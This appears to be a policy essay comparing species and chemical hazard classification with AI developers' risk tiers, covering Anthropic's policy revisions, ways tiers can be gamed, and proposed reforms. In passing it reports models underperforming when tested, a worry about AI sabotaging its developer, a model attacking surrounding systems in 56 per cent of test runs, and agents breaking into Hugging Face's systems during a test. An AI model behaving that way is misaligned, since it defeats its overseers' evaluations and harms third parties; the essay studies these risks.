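Under the 2024 amendment to CLP, a supplier has six months to update a label after finding a new or more severe hazard, and 18 months for most other changes, such as a move to a milder category. Before the amendment, the deadline for more severe hazards was only "without undue delay". Like IUCN, the EU therefore treats evidence of greater danger as more urgent. But the EU requires suppliers to adopt a milder label within 18 months, while IUCN requires a species to wait at least five years before it moves to a lower category.

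Businesses complained about the cost of relabelling so quickly. In 2025 the Commission proposed going back to "without undue delay", and the EU postponed the new deadlines from July 2026 to January 2028 while it considered the proposal.

A chemical can also need a new label because regulators add a hazard class, which IUCN would call a criteria revision. In 2023 the EU added classes for substances that disrupt hormones, among others, and gave suppliers of substances already on the market until November 2026 to comply.

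### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

An AI developer can relax its precautions without lowering any model's tier, either by raising the threshold for a tier or by reducing the safeguards that the tier requires. Anthropic has made both kinds of change, and they are unusually easy to follow because the company publishes its old policies and a log of changes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth to take effect in 2026. IUCN has had only two versions of its criteria since 1994. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because AI models gain new abilities every few months. These are some of Anthropic's main changes:

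| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently led to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The ability, as originally defined, did not justify those safeguards |
| October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them |
| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Abilities don't develop in neat levels |
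| May 2025 | Fewer insider threats covered by ASL-3 security | Theft by insiders added little to the relevant risks |
| February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations | One company could not carry out the strictest measures alone |
| April and July 2026 | New definitions of the automated-research threshold | Earlier wording did not capture what Anthropic meant |

Some of the changes came after Anthropic had trouble following its own rules. In a review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. The October 2024 version allowed more time between assessments and dropped the fixed margin.

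Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes, since rushed tests can miss things and nobody could measure the margin reliably. It also deserves credit for admitting the lapses. But when a company relaxes a rule soon after failing to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or just wants an easier one.

#### A narrower security standard, eight days before it was needed

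On 14 May 2025, Anthropic reduced the number of threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

The standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, whereas it previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have continuing access to systems that process a model's weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with no special skill at stealing data could therefore count as sophisticated because their job gives them access.

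Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological threats behind ASL-3 involve many people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to result from a general way around the filters than from stolen weights. For automated research, its main worry was that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

These arguments have weaknesses. A single thief could publish the weights and give thousands of people an unprotected model. A stolen research model could help a less careful developer catch up. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to defend against them if the defenses don't cover the employees with the most useful access.

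Anthropic might have met the old standard even without the change, perhaps with temporary measures. When it announced ASL-3, it described protections against insiders, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and said it would keep working on more sophisticated insider threats. But it didn't publish enough for outsiders to check whether these measures would have met the old standard.

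#### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to stop developing or releasing a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that general commitment and divided its safeguards into those it planned to adopt anyway and those it recommended for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave several reasons besides its fear of falling behind less careful companies. Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Some of the strictest measures, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had described that level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

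The old commitment was never absolute. A footnote in the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or was about to reach a threshold without equivalent protections, and this created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily have taken it for a binding promise.

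Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, first reacted badly to the rewrite and then became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its example to weaken their own policies. But Anthropic had not reduced any existing safeguards, and it had promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it used only internally.

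They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They preferred that the company state honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it was unlikely to keep. That is a fair point, but a promise to pause can be useful even if a company might break it, because breaking it publicly would damage the company's reputation.

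Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. Another is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker.

Anthropic also replaced some firm requirements with public goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, so readers can see whether it has made a goal easier. One goal was to build, by January 2027, a system that finds ways around Anthropic's filters at least as well as the outsiders the company pays to look for them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met this goal.

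#### What the rewrite changed in practice

The effects became clearer in November 2026, when Anthropic said it had met its automated-research threshold. Under the closest equivalent in the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed security that could stop theft by state-level attackers, or would have had to restrict further training. In the current policy, that level of security is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, keeping central records of its AI development, and using AI to search those records for signs of danger. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and had made no separate announcement on its news or policy pages.

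Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would also have met the 2025 threshold, because the definition has changed. In 2025 Anthropic estimated normal progress at about 35-fold a year, by multiplying a 4.2-fold increase in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. Two years of progress in one year would have been 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. The current policy gives no estimate of normal progress, and its 81-fold figure is only an example.

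When Anthropic rewrote its policy in late February 2026, it removed a lower threshold altogether, the one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it was still using this threshold and said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic's risk reports now cover some of the same topics.

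### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer February 2025 framework, the company's use of the measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

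The two companies' 2025 frameworks had neither a waiting period for moving a model to a lower tier nor a standard list of reasons for doing so. A waiting period suits species partly because populations rise and fall. A trained model doesn't gradually lose its abilities, so a developer would usually lower its tier because of better evidence or a new threshold, which the Red List would class as a non-genuine change.

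Developers can also add or remove whole risk categories. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped using its framework to track how well models can persuade people, and said it would handle that risk through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. A model that was very good at manipulating people could therefore lose a tier at OpenAI and gain one at Google DeepMind without any change in its abilities.

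Some laws now require developers to explain such revisions. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the developer to ask for comments first, whereas ECHA asks for them before its committee decides on a harmonised classification. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect, but the current policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

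## How can a category be gamed, and what prevents it?

A company can try to get a lower category or tier without changing the rule, either by choosing the evidence or by changing what exactly the assessor is classifying. Most such moves are hard to tell apart from ordinary scientific disagreement. For example, a toxicologist might pick a strain of rat because laboratories have always used it, or because it is unlikely to react.

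### Does the funder predict the result?

Bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In 2005 the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes sorted the published animal studies of low doses by who had paid for them. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported a significant effect, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the choice of animal may explain part of it. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, so they were unlikely to detect an effect even if there was one. Toxicologists can check for this problem with a positive control, giving another group of the same animals a substance known to have the effect. If those animals don't react either, a negative result for bisphenol A is weak evidence that it has no effect. Defenders of the industry studies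 replied that these were often larger and closer to regulators' standard methods. Journals are also less likely to publish small academic studies that find no effect.

According to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions*, industry-sponsored studies of drugs, tobacco, nutrition and chemicals favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. The difference remains after researchers allow for other weaknesses in the studies' methods. A sponsor can influence a result without inventing data, for example by choosing which question to study or which results to emphasise.

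Much of the strongest evidence of funding bias comes from medicine. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a review of 48 papers. The review found that sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were more likely to report benefits and less likely to find harms. Conrad and Becker (2011), in *Chemical Safety Studies*, accepted that funding bias existed in medicine but pointed out that nobody had studied it systematically across toxicology. Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. Conrad and Becker also objected to using industry funding as a test of credibility, because governments and environmental groups can also influence the studies they fund.

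In 2014, the US National Academies advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider funding as one possible source of bias when it reviews a study, as *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* explains. They expanded on this advice in 2021. The agency could still use the study, a compromise that seems sensible because manufacturers pay for many of the tests that regulators require, and discarding those tests would leave some chemicals with hardly any data.

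### Invented and withheld results

A laboratory that makes up its data is clearly engaged in manipulation. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large American testing company, made up data in studies of drugs and pesticides in the 1970s, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former managers of fraud. US regulators responded to this and other scandals with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, and the OECD adopted an international version in 1981. Under these rules, a laboratory must write a plan before it starts a study, keep the raw data, have staff outside the study check the work, and let government inspectors in. The OECD also publishes standard test methods, which specify details such as how many animals to use and for how long.

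These rules make it harder to invent a result or change the plan halfway through, but they don't guarantee that the study can detect the harm. For example, a laboratory can follow Good Laboratory Practice while testing a hormone-like chemical on rats that are insensitive to it.

A company can also run honest tests and publish only the favourable results. Suppose a chemical is dangerous, but each study has a 50 per cent chance of detecting this. If the company runs four studies, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will find nothing, and the company can publish that one.

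US law therefore requires companies to tell the EPA immediately if they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. In 2004 the agency accused DuPont of breaking this rule over PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. The company settled in 2005 for $10.25 million in fines and $6.25 million in environmental projects, without admitting liability. Its annual sales were more than $25 billion, so the fine was a weak deterrent.

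Even with such a duty, regulators can't ask for a study they have never heard of. Since 2021 the EU has required companies seeking approval for a pesticide to notify the European Food Safety Authority of supporting studies when they commission them, before anyone knows the results. If a study is later missing from the application, the authority can ask why. For most other chemicals, the EU's REACH regulation requires companies to submit the relevant information they have, but it has no advance register of studies.

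AI developers also know far more about their tests than anyone else. California's Senate Bill 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and protects employees who report such risks. Employees may be the only people who could reveal that a company left out a bad result.

### Where does one species end?

Some people can change a category without changing the data, by redefining the unit being classified. Suppose 1,200 mature lizards live on two hills, 600 on each. As one species, they are too numerous for the Red List's criterion D. If biologists decide that each hill has its own species, both species are Vulnerable, even though the total number of lizards is the same. A conservation group raising money might prefer two species, and a mining company might prefer one.

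Meiri and Mace (2007), in *New Taxonomy and the Origin of Species*, complained that biologists were promoting subspecies to species on inappropriate evidence, which could divert money from other animals. The number of recognised mammal species had risen from 4,659 in 1993 to 5,418 in 2005. One of their examples was the clouded leopard of Borneo and Sumatra, which the World Wildlife Fund announced as a new species in 2007, although Georges Cuvier had described it in 1823. But Meiri and Mace accepted that recent genetic and anatomical studies supported treating it as a species.

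There is little evidence that people split species to get a particular category. Garnett, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, asked IUCN's expert groups how they decide what counts as a species. They found no sign that financial or conservation interests had determined the answer, although in 14 groups one person made all the decisions. However, they relied mostly on what the groups told them, and few experts would volunteer that they had split a species to raise money.

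Two studies also disagree about whether splitting species has raised the threat categories of primates. *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* rejects earlier claims by Garnett and a colleague that splitting harms conservation, partly because the pair gave no evidence for several of them.

Much of the disagreement is about how much proof a new species needs. One group's chair told Garnett and colleagues that it could make sense to accept a plausible species "just in case", because it might be much harder to save by the time everyone agreed. Other groups wait for stronger evidence to avoid spending scarce money on a species that turns out not to exist. Several mammal groups now score each proposal on anatomy, genetics and geography, and give it a green, amber or red rating. In 2016, IUCN planned general principles for such decisions, but it had not finished them by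 July 2025.

IUCN does have firm rules about some other units. An assessor can't list a subpopulation separately if its boundary is a national border rather than a biological one. IUCN lists a species without a formal description only in exceptional cases, and removes it if no description is published or in press within four years.

Assessors also can't make a species look safer by counting animals on farms or in zoos, because the categories cover only wild populations. Introduced animals count only if the introduction was probably meant to save the species, took place near its natural range at least five years ago, and has produced viable offspring. A population that would die out within ten years if people stopped feeding it doesn't count.

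### Just under the cut-off

Chemical manufacturers can change a product's category by changing its recipe. Methylisothiazolinone, a preservative in water-based paints, can cause skin allergies. Since May 2020, the EU has classified mixtures containing at least 15 parts per million of the preservative as skin sensitisers. Paint makers responded partly by using less of it. A paint with 14 parts per million avoids the classification, though it is hardly safer than one with 16.

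Keeping a preservative just below the limit isn't manipulation, because one purpose of the limit is to encourage companies to use less of a harmful ingredient. The EU also reduces the advantage of stopping there. Once the preservative reaches 1.5 parts per million, a tenth of the limit, the label must name it and warn that it may cause an allergic reaction, so people with the allergy can avoid the paint even if it isn't classified.

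Cut-offs are easier to exploit when they apply to each ingredient separately. Under the usual EU limit of 0.1 per cent for Category 1 carcinogens, a product with three different carcinogens at 0.09 per cent each would not be classified as carcinogenic, although together they make up 0.27 per cent of it. A manufacturer gains less by using several poisons in small amounts, because the formula for acute toxicity adds the ingredients' contributions together. The formula normally leaves out ingredients below 1 per cent, but classifiers must include one if they have reason to think it is toxic enough to affect the classification.

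### One version tested, another released

An AI developer can test one version of a model and release another. In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the tested version was experimental, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

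Researchers later reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the launch. Even if all the versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors (the typical size of the random error) above the version's true level, because each score includes some luck.

Unlike Meta, which gained from a high score, a developer that wants to avoid a dangerous tier would gain from a low one. It could test an early version and then train it further, or test a version that refuses most dangerous requests and later relax the refusals. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 and reported on them all, a practice that makes this harder. But developers often have good reasons to keep improving a model after its main tests, so a difference between the tested and released versions doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

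### A perfect score on ExploitBench

A model can do well on a test because it has seen the answers, a problem called benchmark contamination. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and solutions, and the developers may not notice. If a model could solve 60 per cent of a 100-question test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30 questions, its expected score is 72 per cent (30, plus 60 per cent of the other 70).

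OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws were already public, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra took control of the target program far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text.

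During the new test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. This is better evidence than either score, because Astra can't have memorised published solutions to them.

The new test has only 20 questions, so a score of 80 per cent would be compatible with a true success rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. It will also go out of date once developers train models on text from after August 2026. Toxicologists don't have to keep replacing their tests for this reason, because publishing a result doesn't change how a rat reacts to a poison.

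If anything, contamination made Astra look more dangerous, so it would not have helped OpenAI avoid the Critical tier. It would help a developer on tests where a high score indicates safety, such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that saw those requests in training might refuse them but still answer similar ones.

### When a test finds too little

Under-elicitation is the opposite error, in which a test fails to draw out everything a model can do. The testers may give the model poor instructions, too little time or no tools, or they may test a version trained to refuse. A model that refuses nine out of ten tasks can't score above 10 per cent, however capable it is.

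A developer that reports only single attempts could also make a model look harmless to readers who forget that an attacker can try again. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Most under-elicitation is probably accidental, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. But a company that would have to delay a product if its model scored highly has little reason to look for better instructions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it tried hard enough. Testers can reduce the problem by switching off refusals, giving the model the tools an attacker would have, and allowing many attempts. The model itself may also underperform when tested, a problem that species and chemicals do not pose.

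Developers now disclose some of the conditions behind their results. OpenAI stated that Astra's scores on the new test came from the version available to approved security professionals, not the default version, so ordinary users would probably get less help. OpenAI also said it had switched off its usual safeguards in a test of whether models attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none, but these figures don't show how often either model would try in normal use.

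The EU's code of practice goes further by asking signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and to describe their testing in a report to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. There can be good reasons for this, since detailed instructions for getting the best out of a model in a cyberattack would help attackers. IUCN normally publishes where species live, but for a similar reason it lets its specialists withhold the locations of some highly threatened species that poachers could sell, if the specialists can justify doing so.

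### How to challenge a Red List category

The people who decide a category can come under pressure from anyone who has to live with the result. IUCN (2016) requires assessors and reviewers to sign conflict-of-interest declarations, and at least one person who was not involved in the assessment must review it. The assessors have to publish supporting information along with the category and criteria. Anyone may then challenge the listing, but IUCN will not change it for political, emotional or economic reasons. The procedure has these steps:

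1. The objector first tries to settle the matter informally with the specialists responsible for the species.
2. If that fails, the objector submits a petition of up to two pages. IUCN returns it within a month if it doesn't concern the criteria.
3. The two sides have four months to agree. They must work out whether they have different facts or are applying the criteria differently.
4. If they can't agree, each has four months to submit a case of up to eight pages. The data must be public or available to the committee that decides. Each side sees the other's case and can add a one-page reply.
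5. The Standards and Petitions Committee, which may consult outside experts in confidence, has four months to rule.
6. IUCN publishes the ruling and its reasons, along with both cases and the experts' anonymous reviews.

The process can take more than a year. IUCN's senior officials may not intervene in it, and the committee won't consider another petition on the same species without new information. The committee, which had seven members, also wrote the guidelines for applying the criteria (Akçakaya, 2024, *2023 Report of the Standards and Petitions Committee*), so an objector who thinks the guidelines are wrong must appeal to the people who wrote them. IUCN updated the procedure in June 2024, according to its *What's New* page.

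### The long-tailed macaque

In 2022 IUCN moved the long-tailed macaque, a Southeast Asian monkey that laboratories use to test drugs and vaccines, from Vulnerable to Endangered. The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), a US lobby group whose members include companies that buy the monkeys, objected. NABR (2024) says it filed a petition in September 2023 and an expanded one in February 2024.

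Because IUCN doesn't accept economic arguments, NABR couldn't base its case on the monkey's value to medicine. It had to argue about things that the committee could check. In June 2024, the committee's ruling, published by IUCN (2024), found fault with both sides:

| Question | Assessors in 2022 | NABR | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation length | 13.9 years | 9 years | About 10 years |
| Change at a monitored site in Cambodia, 2010 to 2020 | 50% decline | Stable | Decline of just under 30% |
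| What it means that macaques live near people | They face more risks | The species can't be in danger | It probably adds to the risk |

Each side's figures favoured its own conclusion, but that doesn't prove bad faith. The assessors took their generation length from published estimates based partly on captive animals, which may live longer than wild ones. They calculated the 50 per cent decline by comparing the first and last counts in a series that fluctuated widely, when they should have fitted a trend to all the counts.

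The argument over generation length made little difference to the category. At a constant rate, a 30 per cent decline in ten years becomes a 62 per cent decline over three generations if a generation is nine years, 66 per cent if it is ten, and 77 per cent with the assessors' figure. All three results fall within the 50 to 80 per cent range for Endangered under criterion A.

Whether the population had declined at all mattered more. The researchers who counted the monkeys had called the population stable because only 71 per cent of their statistical resamples showed a decline, short of the usual 95 per cent. The committee replied that the Red List is precautionary and doesn't require that much certainty, which is a reasonable reading of the rules. But the committee also wrote that there was 71 per cent certainty to suspect a reduction of more than 60 per cent. That seems too strong, because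 the resamples that showed a decline would have included many declines smaller than 60 per cent.

The committee kept the species in Endangered but ordered a new assessment within eight months. If the assessors did not provide an acceptable one, the species would return to its previous category. They had to consider evidence against their conclusion, report the range of plausible categories, and remove emotive words such as "insidious" and "ominous".

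The new assessment, published in October 2025, put the macaque's decline over the past 30 years at 50 to 70 per cent, so the species stayed Endangered. Aarhus University's *Research contributes to updating the IUCN Red List for the long-tailed macaque* reports that the committee reviewed and approved it. The assessment's lead author, Malene Friis Hansen, had also led the 2022 assessment. Mongabay's *IUCN upholds long tailed macaques endangered status after complaint* (2025) says that IUCN investigated NABR's claim of conflicts of interest and found no breach of its policy.

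NABR still disagrees. Monkeys that people have taken to distant islands don't count towards the Red List category, so IUCN can call the species both endangered and one of the world's most invasive, which NABR found hard to believe. NABR's more serious objection is in *New review of long-tailed macaque population recommends two steps for accurate reassessment* (2025), which cites a journal article that found IUCN had relied on a serious underestimate of the population. Such an error would make the category wrong only if it also affected the estimated decline, because the macaque qualifies by its rate of decline and not by its numbers. NABR has an obvious interest in the answer, but the scientific question remains open.

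The petition process protected only the category. People who can't change a category can still lobby whoever decides how to act on it. Mongabay reports that a proposal to suspend Cambodia's macaque exports under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, failed largely because of countries that buy the monkeys. The US government also declined to protect the species under the Endangered Species Act.

An AI developer usually decides both the tier and how to respond to it, so its sales staff can press colleagues for a lower tier. Outsiders who disagree can publish criticism or complain to a regulator, but they cannot file anything like a Red List petition, which would entitle them to a ruling with reasons.

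## Which of these practices would work for AI risk tiers?

Most of the older systems' practices would work for AI, but only with some adjustment. Developers could start publishing the range of tiers they consider plausible, and their reasons for every change of tier, right away and with little effort. Letting an outside body overrule a developer's choice of tier would do the most to prevent gaming, but it would require a law.

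In this table, "inference" marks a recommendation that comes from the comparison with species and chemicals and not from a published proposal for AI.

| Practice | Verdict for AI | Origin of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed measurement method | Fix the test conditions but keep replacing the questions | Inference |
| Any one criterion is enough | Only with a short list of criteria | Inference |
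| Range of tiers and stated risk tolerance | Adopt now | Published proposals for safety margins; the cut-offs are inference |
| Label for insufficient evidence | Adopt, but only with safeguards attached | Inference |
| Fast up, slow down | Keep the principle and replace the five-year wait | Published proposals for retesting; the rest is inference |
| A reason for every change | Adopt now | Inference |
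| Outside body with power to override | Adopt by law | Published proposals; the procedure is inference |
| Right of outside challenge | Adopt once an outside body exists | Inference |

### Differences that limit the comparison

A five-year wait makes sense for a bird species, but a developer that releases a new generation of models every six months would release ten in that time. The EU's nine-year dispute over titanium dioxide would have outlasted every AI model now in use.

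A solvent's lethal dose also stays the same after the solvent goes on sale, but a released model can gain abilities when somebody gives it better tools, more time to reason or further training. Its tier can therefore become wrong even if the original tests were perfect.

IUCN can check its thresholds against many thousands of species. AI developers have only a few leading models to compare, many of them closely related, and no record of catastrophes to show which tiers were right. They also have to be careful about what they publish, because test questions can end up in a model's training data and an attacker could learn something from a detailed biology test.

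Engineers have similar trouble applying methods from other industries to AI. They can use the failure rates of a reactor's parts to estimate how likely the reactor is to fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that nobody can divide an AI model into parts like these, and that a model may fail in new ways. They still think the method is useful if assessors write down their assumptions and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most risk standards for AI were written for narrower systems, and that scientists haven't reached a stable consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable systems.

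These differences are good reasons not to copy the older systems' numbers. They matter less for procedures such as recording why a category changed.

### Fix the test conditions, replace the questions

Two companies can now give the same model different tiers because one of them allowed it more attempts or better tools during testing. Outsiders often can't tell, since frameworks include little detail about testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, notes that the framework doesn't detail its capability tests.

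Anthropic's experience is the best argument against setting a fixed method. In October 2024 it dropped its requirement to specify tests in advance, because such tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It removed a rule about using 1 per cent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, because research could make any such method outdated.

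Those are strong objections to a fixed list of questions, but developers could still agree on the conditions of a test. For example, they could switch off refusals, provide the tools an attacker would have, allow ten attempts per task and test the version they intend to release. An outside body could keep the questions secret and replace them every few months. It would also have to review the conditions, perhaps once a year, as people find better ways to use models.

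New questions may be harder than the old ones, so the body would need to adjust the threshold. It could do this by testing several older models on both sets. If three of them scored 40, 50 and 60 per cent on the old questions and 30, 40 and 50 per cent on the new ones, a threshold of 50 per cent would become 40 per cent. The adjustment would be rough with so few models, and developers would have to keep their old models available.

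As with the pH rule for eye damage, a high score should be enough to put a model in a tier, but assessors should still be able to put a low-scoring model in that tier based on other evidence. This would partly address Anthropic's worry about missed risks.

The approach suits cybersecurity better than biology, because even a well-standardised biology test would leave more to judgement. Developers could publish the conditions and scores of biology tests without publishing the questions.

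### Let one criterion decide, but keep the list short

A model can be excellent at finding security flaws and poor at writing convincing scam emails, so averaging the two scores could hide the danger. OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity and Anthropic's automated-research threshold already have two conditions each, and a model needs to meet only one of them. Other thresholds could use the same rule, with a published code showing which condition the model met.

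As on the Red List, every extra criterion adds false alarms. Eight independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag 34 per cent of safe models. Requiring a second test to confirm each positive result would cut that to about 2 per cent. But if each test detects a real danger 80 per cent of the time, two tests would both detect it only 64 per cent of the time.

Developers could reduce both problems by using three or four criteria per domain, each covering a different route to severe harm, and by applying the higher tier's safeguards while they run the confirming test. At least one criterion should cover a complete attack. Raman and colleagues recommend examining how capabilities interact, because a model might narrowly miss the threshold for each step of an attack and still be able to carry out the whole attack.

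### Publish the range and the cut-off

A developer should publish every tier it considers plausible and the probability below which it counts a tier as ruled out, rather than saying only that it "cannot rule out" a tier.

Several groups have proposed something close to this. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to include a margin of safety, partly because estimates of rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford memo that proposed tiers based on expected harm, recommends setting margins according to how inaccurate the measurements are, with larger margins in higher tiers.

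For example, a developer might rule out the High tier only if the chance that a model belonged there was below 10 per cent, and the Critical tier only if that chance was below 5 per cent. If the threshold for High were 50 per cent on a 200-question test, a model would have to score about 4.5 percentage points below it to stay out of High. It would have to score about 6 points below a similar threshold to stay out of Critical. With 800 questions both margins would halve, so more thorough testing would reduce the developer's chance of a false alarm.

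Developers could calculate the margin from each test's own error instead of using a fixed margin like the one Anthropic dropped, but this would cover only the error that comes from which questions the testers happened to pick. They would have to add an allowance for gains from better tools, based on how much earlier models improved after release. Where a developer has no numerical test, several experts could each estimate the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer could publish the lowest, middle and highest estimates.

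AI tiers trigger safeguards directly, so their cut-off, unlike IUCN's risk tolerance, has to reflect the cost of protection. A 10 per cent cut-off makes sense if missing a danger would cost about ten times as much as the safeguards. The cut-off should still be the same for every company and should not depend on how profitable a model is.

Agencies and businesses are among those harmed when restrictions take away AI's help in fixing vulnerabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. Caputo and colleagues think that risk management should eventually take such benefits into account, but that nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them with the risks.

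Too much caution also makes a tier less informative. If every leading model is rated High because nobody can rule that rating out, the rating no longer distinguishes between them. Publishing the range of plausible tiers for each model would help, because readers could tell which models are clearly High and which only might be.

### Give untested models a label with safeguards

A model that nobody has tested for biological risk can look the same as one that passed every test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* already lists areas where the company was still working on threat models and tests, including long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance, but it doesn't show which models lack evidence.

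A label for insufficient evidence would fill this gap, but it shouldn't copy the Red List's Data Deficient category exactly, because species in that category don't automatically get protection. If the AI label brought no safeguards, or weaker ones than the High tier does, a developer that expected a bad result would be better off not testing.

A model with this label should therefore have the same safeguards in the untested domain as a model rated High there. Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach safeguards to tiers. A company could choose any combination that lowers the risk enough, or a regulator could require specific measures. Requiring specific measures suits an untested model better because nobody can calculate how much its risk needs to fall.

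Regulators could limit the label to models above a computing threshold and smaller ones that do unusually well on a quick test, since it shouldn't apply to every small model on the internet. They should also set a deadline, perhaps six months, for the developer to provide results or restrict the model further. Otherwise a company satisfied with the safeguards could leave the label in place forever.

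Safeguards for the High tier wouldn't be enough for an untested model that might be Critical. Caputo and colleagues suggest using a model's computing power, data and design to forecast its abilities before training, then assigning a preliminary tier based on the forecast. If the forecast included the Critical tier, the developer would need that tier's safeguards during training. Such forecasts are less reliable for specialised biology models and for models that improve a lot with longer reasoning.

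### Move up in days and down in months

Developers can act quickly on signs of danger. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra almost as soon as it could no longer rule out Critical. It had also reacted quickly earlier, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had not been involved. It held back certain larger runs for longer.

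Moving a model to a higher tier quickly depends on noticing that its risk has increased. Caputo and colleagues recommend retesting at set points during and after training, and again after release if new tools or more capable attackers change the risk. To save money, testers could group similar older models and test one from each group, but researchers would first have to confirm that similar models gain about equally from new tools.

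A trained model's test scores vary by chance, even though its abilities don't fluctuate as an animal population does, and a developer can choose when to retest. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of giving a misleadingly low score, a developer that ran ten tests and submitted the lowest score would have a 40 per cent chance of submitting a misleading one.

The main protection should therefore be registering every test before it starts and combining all the results. A developer could then lower a model's tier after two full assessments at least three months apart. That gap would give people time to find better ways to use the model, and it would fit Anthropic's current schedule of publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The developer could correct clear mistakes immediately.

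A developer could avoid the wait by giving the model a new name, so a successor should start in the same tier as the model it replaces. The developer could still place a much smaller successor in a lower tier if test results justified it.

### Record why each tier or rule changed

A short list of reasons would show readers whether a model had changed or only its paperwork. AI needs a somewhat different list from the Red List's:

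- The developer trained the model further.
- New tools or methods increased what it can do.
- Better tests changed the estimate.
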